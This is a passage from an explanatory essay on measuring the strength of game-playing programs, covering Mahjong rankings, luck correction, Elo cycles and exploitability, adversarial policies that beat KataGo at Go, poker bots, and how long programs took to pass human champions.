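Suphx and the human group both played mostly against opponents well below the top level. enya, who finished first in the expert room's monthly ranking, describes the room in *ネット麻雀「天鳳」で月間TOPになった話* as a mix of intermediate and advanced players. Its ranking for February 2022 included 8,292 players. Suphx and the human group therefore faced similar opposition, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But as with the poker win rates in the previous section, doing better against a shared group of weaker opponents doesn't guarantee doing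 better when playing each other at the same table, and nobody has tested a program over thousands of games against phoenix-room players.

Opponents could also have played differently against a program they recognised. NAGA used a bot account and posted the result of each match on Twitter. Li and colleagues don't discuss whether people at the table knew they were facing Suphx, though they cite comments by top players on its strong defence. Recognising the program probably mattered less than it did for Kasparov or Lee Sedol, because Tenhou assigns opponents at random and a player who finds a way to hold back the program may help one of the other two to win.

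### LuckyJ and later programs

LuckyJ reached 10 dan on 30 May 2023, according to Haobo Fu, the principal researcher at Tencent who announced it. He gives its stable rank as 10.68, which he says is higher than that of any human or other program with more than 1,000 games in the expert room.

With only 1,145 games, the margin of error is about 2.1 dan, so LuckyJ's true stable rank could plausibly be below 9 or above 12. Its lead of 3.2 dan over the pooled human players is statistically significant, but its lead of 1.9 dan over Suphx is not, because the margin of error for that comparison is about 2.2 dan. LuckyJ is probably the stronger program, but the server results alone leave some doubt.

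Fu compared LuckyJ with every other regular in the expert room, and LuckyJ did better than all of them. This is impressive because, among thousands of players, a few will have been lucky enough to get results well above their true level. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the strongest players tend to leave for the phoenix room before they have played 1,000 expert-room games at their best.

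TechNode's *Tencent's Mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023) also reports how many games each program needed to reach 10 dan: 1,321 for LuckyJ, 5,373 for Suphx and 26,598 for NAGA. LuckyJ's quick climb adds little to the evidence from its stable rank. A player who finished in each place as often as LuckyJ did would rise from 4 dan to 10 dan in about 1,000 expert-room games, so the two figures mostly reflect the same results. If the count of games ended soon after LuckyJ reached 10 dan, its stable rank of 10.68 is also likely to be somewhat too high, because a lucky program reaches 10 dan sooner and has fewer later games to offset its lucky results.

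NAGA reached 10 dan well after its 2020 figures, which put its stable rank at 6.64. At that level, it would have been very unlikely to climb so high. It had probably improved in the meantime, although playing 26,598 games also gave it many more chances to reach 10 dan.

Evidence from matches against professionals is more limited. TechNode reports that LuckyJ beat six professionals at invitational events under Chinese official rules, which use a different scoring system from Tenhou's. It doesn't give the number of games, so it's hard to know how much of the result was luck. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) describes JueJong, a program that beat a human champion in 2022 in a one-on-one version of the official game, where no third or fourth player can affect the result.

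The same paper calls Suphx the strongest program for Japanese Mahjong and says that the four-player official game "still needs to be solved". LuckyJ's higher stable rank makes the first claim doubtful, but it could still be right given the margin of error.

### Replaying the same tiles

Researchers testing one program against another can remove some of the luck by fixing the order of the tiles. Li and colleagues generated a million games in advance and had each version of Suphx play them against three copies of a deliberately undertrained version. Each evaluation took two days on 20 graphics processors. With a million games, the margin of error was about 0.05 dan, small enough to show which training methods helped. As with AlphaGo's self-play ratings, however, the opponents were versions of the same program, so a one-dan gain against them might not mean a one-dan gain against people.

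The research platform Botzone used a similar duplicate format for its 2026 Mahjong contest between programs. Every entrant can face the same tiles from the same seat, so nobody wins by being dealt better hands. Duplicate play works less well in Mahjong than in poker, because a player can claim an opponent's discard and change whose turn comes next. This changes which tiles the players draw afterwards, unless the organisers give each seat its own supply.

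Four-player results between programs can be hard to interpret. In *Method for Constructing Artificial Intelligence Player with Abstraction to Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Kurita and Hoki seated their program with Bakuuchi and two copies of a weaker program for 3,557 short games. Much of their program's good average place, 2.23, came from beating the weaker pair. They instead compared its place with Bakuuchi's in each game. The average difference was 0.057 of a place, with a margin of error of about 0.060, so the two programs were close in strength and the games did not quite show which was stronger.

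Fixed tiles are much less practical for matches with people, because each deal has to be played several times by different people, and anyone who played a deal twice could remember the tiles.

### Subtracting the luck of the draw

*Efficient Performance Estimation for Mahjong Players* (Ogami, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo, adapts the luck correction from poker to Mahjong. AIVAT needs the program's full strategy, but Ogami's method corrects only for luck in the tiles, so it works from ordinary game records and can assess humans as well as programs.

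A whole Mahjong game is too long to evaluate in one step, so the method divides it into rounds. After each round, a neural network predicts the player's final place from the scores. If the prediction improves from 2.5 to 2.1, the round was worth 0.4 of a place. The method then subtracts the part of that change due to luck.

Most of the correction is for luck in the tiles drawn during play. As in AIVAT, the method compares the estimated value of the position after each draw with the average over all the tiles that could have been drawn. The difference is the estimated luck of that draw, which averages zero over many draws. The method makes similar corrections for the opening hand, which it compares with a few random alternatives, and for hidden bonus tiles that can raise the value of a winning hand.

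Ogami trained the value estimates on phoenix-room games from 2015 to 2021 and tested them on people who had each played more than 6,000 games, none of which were in the training data. The corrections reduced the variance of a player's results by 45.5%. The drawn tiles accounted for 39.9 percentage points of that, the opening hands for about 3 and the hidden bonus tiles for 2. The same precision would therefore take 45.5% fewer games, so a test like Suphx's would need about 3,140 games instead of 5,760, or a little over two months instead of four.

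Ogami's method reduces the number of games needed by a factor of 1.8. This is a useful saving but a small one compared with poker, where AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed in the DeepStack match by a factor of 44. Ogami's method doesn't remove any of the luck that comes from players' decisions, such as an opponent happening to discard the tile someone needs. More computing power may narrow the gap, since training ended before the network had learned all it could from the data.

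Ogami also checked that the corrected results didn't favour particular players. For players with enough games, the corrected and actual average places agreed to within 0.06 of a place. This suggests there were no large errors, but the gap between Suphx and the 10-dan humans was only about 0.05 of a place, so the check could miss a bias as large as the difference researchers might want to measure. The mathematical argument that the luck averages zero is a better reason to trust the corrected results, as long as the value estimates are fixed before anyone sees the games.

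The thesis estimates average finishing place, not stable rank. The same approach should work for the share of games in which a player comes first, second or last, and those shares are enough to calculate stable rank. If the saving were the same, Suphx's margin of error would shrink from 0.76 dan to about 0.56.

Grading each discard with a strong program could reduce the number of matches needed by much more. An earlier study that Ogami describes found that error rates from about 16 matches were as informative as average finishing places from 500. But when Ogami used a 7-dan program to grade discards, the error rates separated players in different rooms but did not identify the better players within the phoenix room, where many were probably at least as good as the program.

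## Can a top-rated program still be beaten?

Elo ratings predict results well as long as a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. They fail when players form a cycle, as three rock-paper-scissors programs do if one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. If each pair plays equally often, all three programs score 50% and get the same rating. Elo's formula then predicts an even score for every pair, although one program in each pair always wins.

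No other set of ratings would fit, even if the wins were less one-sided. Suppose that paper scores 76% against rock, rock 76% against scissors, and scissors 76% against paper. A 76% score corresponds to a 200-point lead, so paper must be 200 points above rock, and rock 200 above scissors. That puts paper 400 points above scissors, with an expected score of 91%, but its actual score is 24%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the general condition. If $p_{AB}$ is A's share of the points against B, Elo ratings can match the results exactly only if every three players satisfy

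$$D_{AB} + D_{BC} + D_{CA} = 0, \qquad D_{AB} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}$$

In this example the sum is 600.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when there are cycles, the final ratings also depend on who plays whom. If paper and scissors never meet, paper finishes 400 points above scissors and 200 above rock. If paper and rock never meet instead, rock finishes 400 points above paper, even though every program plays exactly as before.

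Balduzzi and colleagues point out that copies of a player also distort ratings. Suppose three programs play like rock, paper and scissors, so that each always beats one of the others and always loses to the other. If a second scissors program joins them, rock has two opponents it always beats, and paper has two it always loses to. The best-fitting ratings then put rock about 183 points above paper, even though paper beats rock in every game.

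Elo can misrank players even when they don't form a cycle, according to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022). Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B always beats C. A has a winning score against both opponents, but B gets the higher rating because it scores 72.5% overall, compared with 55% for A.

Real programs also form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle between the Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its value network and the other on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version scored 70% against the policy version, the policy version scored 100% against Zen, and Zen scored 60% against the value version. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

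### The field and the worst opponent

A rating describes how a player does on average against a particular field of opponents. Exploitability describes how it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. It applies most cleanly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If $u(t, s)$ is what an opponent using strategy $t$ wins on average from a player using $s$, and $v$ is what that opponent would win if both sides played the equilibrium, the exploitability of $s$ is

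$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_t u(t, s) - v$$

In rock-paper-scissors for one point a game, choosing at random has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can beat it on average. Always choosing paper has an exploitability of one point, the highest possible. But if 60% of opponents choose rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the paper player wins an average of 0.4 points a game while the random player breaks even, so the paper player would rank first despite being the most exploitable.

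Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, so every Go program must have weaknesses that a perfect opponent could exploit. Whether an opponent can beat one in practice depends on how hard those weaknesses are to find.

### A ring of stones

KataGo, which the world's top-ranked Go player beat 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, had a weakness that much worse players could exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones that searched more deeply.

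The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

Training a second opponent against the corrected program exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by leaving it with no empty points next to it. The opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

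A program trained to beat KataGo won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. Under Elo's formula, the score would put the trained program 623 points above KataGo. But amateurs can beat the trained program because it plays ordinary Go badly. Since amateurs lose to KataGo, the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

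More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the trained opponent's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on the server KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. The trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against them, which suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

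### Why training missed it

KataGo learned mostly from games against itself. Both sides misjudged rings in the same way, so they rarely attacked them, and the program had little chance to learn to defend them. A mistake like this can remain after millions of games if the program rarely reaches the positions that would expose it. Search doesn't reliably fix it either, because the program uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions.

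KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network caused the weakness, because such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might misread a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the program reached the level of top humans when it examined 32,768 positions per move. With twice as much search, it still lost 78% of its games to an opponent that used a ring. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, though their experiments don't prove it.

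### Defences against the last attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. This worked against the original opponent, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then gave the opponent more training against the improved program, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer versions:

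| Program | Positions per move | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more ring training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring training | 65,536 | 56% |
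| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different opponents with different amounts of training, so a higher win rate doesn't always mean a weaker defence.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick that didn't need a ring. The opponent got the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This won 91% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more deeply.

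For the nine-round defence, researchers alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. The final version of KataGo beat every opponent it had trained against, but lost to the one trained afterwards to beat it. The researchers then trained a new opponent from outside those rounds, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. This opponent won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

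A known attack takes relatively little computing to block. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. But the program learns to handle the particular rings it has seen, and a slightly different ring can still fool it. A human beginner can recognise all of them once the trick has been explained. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't cover later versions of KataGo.

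### A lifetime against Cepheus

Poker researchers have calculated exploitability exactly in one game that people really play, two-player limit hold'em. Cepheus, a program completed at the University of Alberta in 2015, loses an average of 0.986 mbb/g, or about 0.1 bb/100, to a perfect opponent. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that computing its strategy took over 900 processor-years and storing it takes 11 terabytes.

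Its makers call the game "essentially solved", meaning that a human lifetime of play would be too short to show reliably that the strategy is imperfect. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands, each with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, this player would need an edge of

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

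or 1.05 mbb/g. Even a perfect opponent's edge over Cepheus is slightly smaller than that.

Cepheus can't be beaten by any meaningful amount, but it doesn't try to win as much as possible from weak opponents. Several older programs with serious weaknesses lost to it only slowly. Provost and colleagues explain that their own test has the same limitation because its opponent is a program close to equilibrium. The test detects actions that lose money against perfect play, but not sound actions chosen too often or too rarely, such as always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

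### Worse than folding every hand

No-limit hold'em has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, but Lisý and Bowling found a way to calculate a lower bound. Their method, local best response, uses the program's full strategy. It starts by treating each of the program's 1,326 possible private hands as equally likely, except those containing a card it holds itself. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities according to how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming that nobody will bet again unless the program folds immediately. Because the method plays by the ordinary rules, a perfect opponent must win at least as much as it does.

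Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. Local best response won about 330 bb/100 from Act1, 402 from Slumbot and more than 470 from each of the other two. The programs would have lost only 75 by folding every hand. Act1 lost less than Slumbot, which had narrowly beaten it in the competition.

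Most of the losses came from the programs grouping similar hands and playing them the same way. They couldn't respond accurately to an opponent who kept track of every hand. Local best response could win heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the programs had prepared for.

Slumbot did better in later tests, but still poorly. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, found that local best response won 139 bb/100 against a newer version. Their own method, which better estimates what will happen later in the hand, won 177. Slumbot had probably improved, but the higher figure shows that local best response had missed some of its weakness.

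A program can pass the test and still be highly exploitable. One program that kept every hand separate but considered only a few bet sizes beat local best response by 54 bb/100 when both sides kept to those sizes. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes, it beat the program by 240 bb/100. Moravčík and colleagues found that local best response lost money against DeepStack. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that a better method would find.

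Beating professionals is even weaker evidence that a program can't be beaten. A win shows only that those players didn't find a profitable counter-strategy in the time they had. Libratus's opponents studied its play every evening, but they saw only the hands that came up, while local best response can look up what a program would do with any hand. Claudico, which also relied on a simplified version of the game, lost to professionals by 9.2 bb/100. If it was as exploitable as the competition programs, the professionals won only a small fraction of what they could have.

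### No guarantee at a table of three

In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but there is no such guarantee with three or more players.

Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would lose two points. Everyone choosing tails is also an equilibrium. If one player always chooses heads and the other two always choose tails, the first player loses two points every round, even though all three are using equilibrium strategies. A player who chooses at random still loses an average of one point a round against two opponents who have agreed to choose the same side.

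Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not have protected Pluribus at six-player poker or Suphx at four-player Mahjong against every possible combination of opponents. Their results therefore apply to the kind of opponents they faced.

### More than one number per player

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two repairs for ratings. The simpler one, multidimensional Elo, gives each player a rating $r$ plus at least two extra numbers, $x$ and $y$, that describe its style. With two extra numbers, player $i$'s expected score against player $j$ is

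$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j)}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are coordinates, the rock, paper and scissors programs can have equal ratings and be evenly spaced around a circle. The extra term then favours each program over the next by the same amount. For the cycle involving Zen and the two versions of AlphaGo, this model predicted scores of 72%, 98% and 55%, close to the actual 70%, 100% and 60%. That comparison involved only eight programs, and extra numbers make a small table of results easier to fit. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also notes that adding copies of players can still distort the method's results.

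Another system, the disc rating, gives each player one score for skill and another for consistency, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023).

Nash averaging, the second repair from Balduzzi and colleagues, deals with the copies. Two imaginary people each choose a mixture of players, trying to beat the other's mixture. The equilibrium is a mixture that no other can beat on average, and each player's rating is its average result against that mixture, measured in log-odds. If more than one mixture qualifies, the method uses the most evenly spread one. In rock-paper-scissors, each program gets a third of the weight. If a second scissors program joins, the two scissors programs share that third, and all the ratings stay at zero.

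The same method can weight tasks as well as opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, most of them programs, on 54 Atari games. The human player tied for first with the best programs, which suggests that the programs led on a plain average partly because of which games were chosen.

Nash averaging also has drawbacks. A small change in the results can change the weights abruptly, and the final ratings may depend on only a few opponents or tasks. The method is also hard to extend to games with many players. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier extension lost the protection against copies, and proposes a method to restore it.

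Nash averaging can also give ratings that few people would find useful. Suppose the only players are KataGo, an opponent trained to beat it and an amateur. The trained opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the trained opponent, each in 97.3% of their games. Nash averaging would rate all three equally. This correctly reflects that each player usually loses to one of the others, but a Go student looking for a teacher would still be right to prefer KataGo.

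### Average play or worst case?

Cycles may be less of a problem among strong players than these examples suggest. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the top. They compare this pattern to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Players of middling skill can succeed with many different styles, each with its own weaknesses, while the strongest players have fewer weaknesses that a particular style can exploit.

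They tested this on a selection of games, with about 1,000 programs for most of them. They made the programs by varying how far and how randomly standard search methods looked ahead. They then found the equilibrium mixture among the programs, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The middle groups were the largest, as they had predicted. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern among human players of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at middling skill in over 10,000 online games.

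Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses artificial players that identify themselves to each other through the patterns of their opening stones, after which one resigns according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play that way to win, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary players will meet such cycles.

The KataGo result is harder to dismiss, because a top-rated program lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues see it as evidence against the idea that results become more consistent as skill rises. But Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and they didn't train any program to exploit a particular opponent. Cycles may well be rare among strong programs that all try to play well, but still easy to create deliberately.

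"Superhuman" is therefore usually a claim about average play. That claim is well supported for KataGo, which beats strong players when they play ordinary Go. The stronger claim, that no human can reliably beat it, was false for the versions that Pelrine and others defeated. Cepheus comes close to meeting that standard in limit hold'em, but nobody has shown the same for a no-limit program. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how hard a program is to beat reliably by how much computing it takes to train a successful opponent, and by whether the program makes game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid.

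Comparing KataGo's worst case with a human's is somewhat unfair to the program, because it did not learn between games while its opponent practised against it. A professional who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for it in the next. Nobody can play millions of training games against an unchanging copy of a professional, so no one knows what weaknesses those games would reveal in a person.

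## How wide is the range of human skill, and how fast did programs cross it?

In chess, beginners and champions are a little over 2,000 Elo points apart. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, measures the range in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) from 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's peak of 2882. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, prefers 600 for a young adult who has just learned the game. The bottom of the range is partly a matter of choice, since beginners seldom play in rated tournaments and FIDE no longer lists anyone below 1400.

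European Go ratings run from 100 points at 20 kyu to 2900 for the best players, a range which one calculation puts at only about 2,300 Elo points. The calculation comes from a French Go mailing list, and Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) report it in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*. Weak players need a lead of 400 European points to win 75% of their games, while strong amateurs need only 100. The calculation therefore divided the range into steps that each give the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, and converted the resulting 12 steps to Elo. The true figure is probably larger, because complete beginners start some ten grades below 20 kyu and the calculation used only whole grades.

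Poker win rates can't be used to measure such a distance, because they can't be added across pairs of players. But they do show how unequal even professionals can be. After the luck adjustment, four of DeepStack's opponents lost more than 100 bb/100, while Martin Sturc lost about 7.

In Mahjong, stable rank covers only the upper part of the range of human skill, because Tenhou keeps beginners out of the expert room. An average player there has a stable rank of 5 dan, while the 10-dan players had a pooled stable rank of 7.46. In every hundred games, the 10-dan players finished first three more times and last four or five fewer times than an average player in the room.

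### Counting levels of skill

László Mérő's 1990 book *Ways of Thinking* proposed a unit for comparing any two games. Line up players from the world champion down to a typical adult beginner, so that each expects to score 75% against the next, and count the steps. The backgammon writer Bill Robertie uses the same 75% step in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), and Cauwet and colleagues define theirs at 60%. Under Elo's formula, a 75% step is worth 191 points and a 60% step is worth 70. The three published counts are:

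| Game | Mérő (75%) | Robertie (75%) | Cauwet and colleagues (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 25 | 40 | at least 40 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 14 | – | at least 11 |
| Chess | 11 | 14 | at least 16 |
| Checkers | 10 | 8 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 10 | 8 | at least 4 |
| Poker | – | 8 | at least 1 |

Mérő's figures come from Regan's memory of a discussion of the book, and Robertie calls his own chart rough. A more serious problem is that the last column counts 60% steps, and a 75% step is 2.7 times as long, so the counts there should be much higher than the others. The chess range of 600 to 2800 is 2,200 points, which would make 31 steps of 60%, about twice the number in the table. Go has 40 steps under both definitions, which would mean about 7,600 Elo points with 75% steps but 2,800 with 60% steps.

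All three lists give Go a much wider range of skill than chess. The European ratings put the two games much closer, with 12 steps for Go and 11 for chess, before adding anything for the beginners missing from the Go ratings. Go probably has the wider range, but these counts are too rough to show that it is twice as wide.

Even an exact count of steps would depend on what counts as one game. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, an online essay, gives two invented examples. In "deca-chess", two players play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more takes the match. In "coin-chess", the players toss a three-sided coin. One side means the first player wins, another means the second player wins, and the third means they play a normal game of chess. Both require the same knowledge as chess. Ignoring draws, a player with a 54% chance of winning each game has a 60% chance of winning a deca-chess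 match, so the 31 steps of chess grow to nearly 80. In coin-chess, the better player needs to win 80% of the chess games to win 60% overall, so the 31 steps shrink to nine. With a 75% threshold, coin-chess has no steps at all, because nobody can win more than two-thirds of the time.

Robertie accounts for length by comparing contests that last four to five hours, so one tournament chess game corresponds to a 25-point backgammon match. This solves the problem with deca-chess but not the one with coin-chess. The essay suggests a different unit, the gap between a player's half-hearted play and best effort. One reader objected that a contest over who is taller would then count as one of the deepest games, since effort hardly changes the result. Cauwet and colleagues make a similar point about the original definition, under which "who was born first" is an extremely deep game.

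### Is poker mostly luck?

German courts treat poker as a game of chance but skat, a three-player card game, as a game of skill. Economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler tested this distinction on more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, according to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020). They rated the players with a version of Elo's system and compared how widely ratings spread in each game. In a game of pure luck, all players would have the same true rating.

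Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, explains the method. Each player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$ after every match, as in chess, but the researchers choose $K$ separately for each game so that the ratings predict the results as well as possible:

$$K^* = \arg\min_K \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(S_t - E_t(K)\bigr)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of matches. The measure of skill is the standard deviation of the ratings.

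Economists compared the range of skill in different games by the standard deviation of players' ratings, which was more than 170 points for chess and no more than 30 for poker and skat. As a benchmark for a game that is half luck, they replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, which cut the chess figure to 45. Since poker and skat both fell below that, the economists concluded that each game is more than half luck. Even so, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has roughly a 75% chance of being ahead after a hundred games.

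The method probably understates the range of skill in games with a lot of luck. A chess player rated 170 points above the opposition scores about 73%. If coin tosses decide half the games, the score falls to 61%, which still corresponds to a lead of 80 points, but the measured lead was only 45. The likely reason is that noisy results favour a small $K$, which keeps players with few games close to their starting rating. It is therefore fairer to compare poker with the coin-toss benchmark than with ordinary chess, though the data sets may still differ in how many games each person played.

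The length of a contest matters as much here as it did for counting levels. Lambrecht studied two-player tournaments on PokerStars, including only people who had played at least 25. In regular hold'em tournaments, where each player starts with 1,500 chips, the standard deviation of ratings was 22.9 points. A player at the top 1% mark would beat one at the bottom 1% mark in 66.9% of tournaments, a gap of 122 points. In a faster format, with 500 chips and less time to think but the same rules for playing a hand, the standard deviation fell to 5.4 points and the stronger player would win 54.4% of tournaments. Courts deciding whether poker is "mostly" luck therefore need to specify how much play they are considering.

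### From beginner to champion

The time programs took to cross the human range also depends on where the count begins and ends:

| Game | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program plays at about 800 (1957) | Rybka passes Kasparov's best rating (2006) | 49 |
| Chess | A program plays at about 800 (1957) | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | 40 |
| Chess | Belle passes 2200 (1983) | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | 14 |
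| Go | Programs are better than beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie (2017) | at least 30 |
| Go | Programs are at 6 dan on KGS (by 2015) | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie (2017) | about 2 |
| Two-player limit poker | Polaris narrowly loses to professionals (2007) | Cepheus essentially solves the game (2015) | 8 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | Claudico loses to professionals (2015) | Libratus beats professionals (2017) | about 2 |

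AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took 49 years to cross the range of human skill, but both endpoints are uncertain. The starting point, a rating of 800 in 1957, comes from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts ends the count in 2006 rather than 1997, because winning one short match didn't prove that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. In 2006 the Swedish list SSDF rated the engine Rybka at 2902, above Kasparov's 2851, but the link between SSDF's ratings and human ratings was unreliable. Regan estimates that engines gained about 25 points a year after Deep Blue, so an error of 100 points in the list would move the date by about four years.

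*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Grace bases the end date on AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 score against an earlier version in 2017. If the AlphaGo that played Ke Jie could win even 11% of its games against him, Zero should have won more than half. This assumes that gains against another program carry over to people, but AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins point to the same year.

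Chess programs reached master level with Belle in 1983 and took another 14 years to beat the champion. Go programs spent decades at amateur level, then went from strong amateur to champion in about two years. A single program can cross the range even faster. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Those three days include only the time the methods took to run, not the 30 years researchers took to find them.

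AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists similar studies of draughts and the video game StarCraft, but none of poker or Mahjong. The match records for poker and Mahjong begin with programs that were already strong, such as Polaris (poker) in 2007 and Suphx (Mahjong) in 2019. These records show roughly when programs passed good human players, but not how long the programs took to reach that level from beginner level.

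### What an extra half-move buys

Chess programs gained about 64 points a year between 1957 and 1977, if Moravec's starting figure is right, and about 40 a year over the next two decades. Computers became much faster in both periods, so researchers tried to work out how much a given amount of computing power adds to a program's strength.

Ken Thompson put Belle's gain at about 200 points per extra half-move, although Regan notes that the gain shrank beyond a depth of seven. With the basic search methods of the time, each extra half-move meant examining about six times as many positions, or 2.6 doublings, so the gain was about 77 points per doubling. David Levy and Monty Newborn's estimate was reasonably close, at 50 to 70 points per doubling of a computer's speed. Their figure is sometimes mistaken for the gain from an extra half-move. Modern engines skip so many unpromising moves that searching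 one half-move deeper takes less than twice as long, so a half-move is no longer a fixed amount of computing.

Researchers found it hard to establish whether the gains from searching deeper shrink with depth. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) note that a program usually scored about 80% against a copy searching one half-move less, a lead of 241 rating points, and that this lead seemed to hold steady as searches got deeper. Games such as Othello and checkers had already shown declining gains, and they argued that chess does too.

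Confirming this took thousands of games per match. With 1,000 games and an 80% score, the margin of error is about 27 rating points either way, and comparing two such matches widens it to nearly 40. Ernst Heinz played 17,150 games between copies of the engine Fritz 6 at depths from 5 to 12 half-moves and showed with 95% confidence that the gains declined. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline also depends on how well the program evaluates positions and how far ahead one side is, so no single curve applies to every chess program.

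A more recent experiment covers a much wider range of computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 essay, took Stockfish 8 at its CCRL rating of 3302 and repeatedly halved its thinking time, playing each version against the next slower one. Grouping the twelve halvings into three sixteen-fold cuts gives:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
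| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 |

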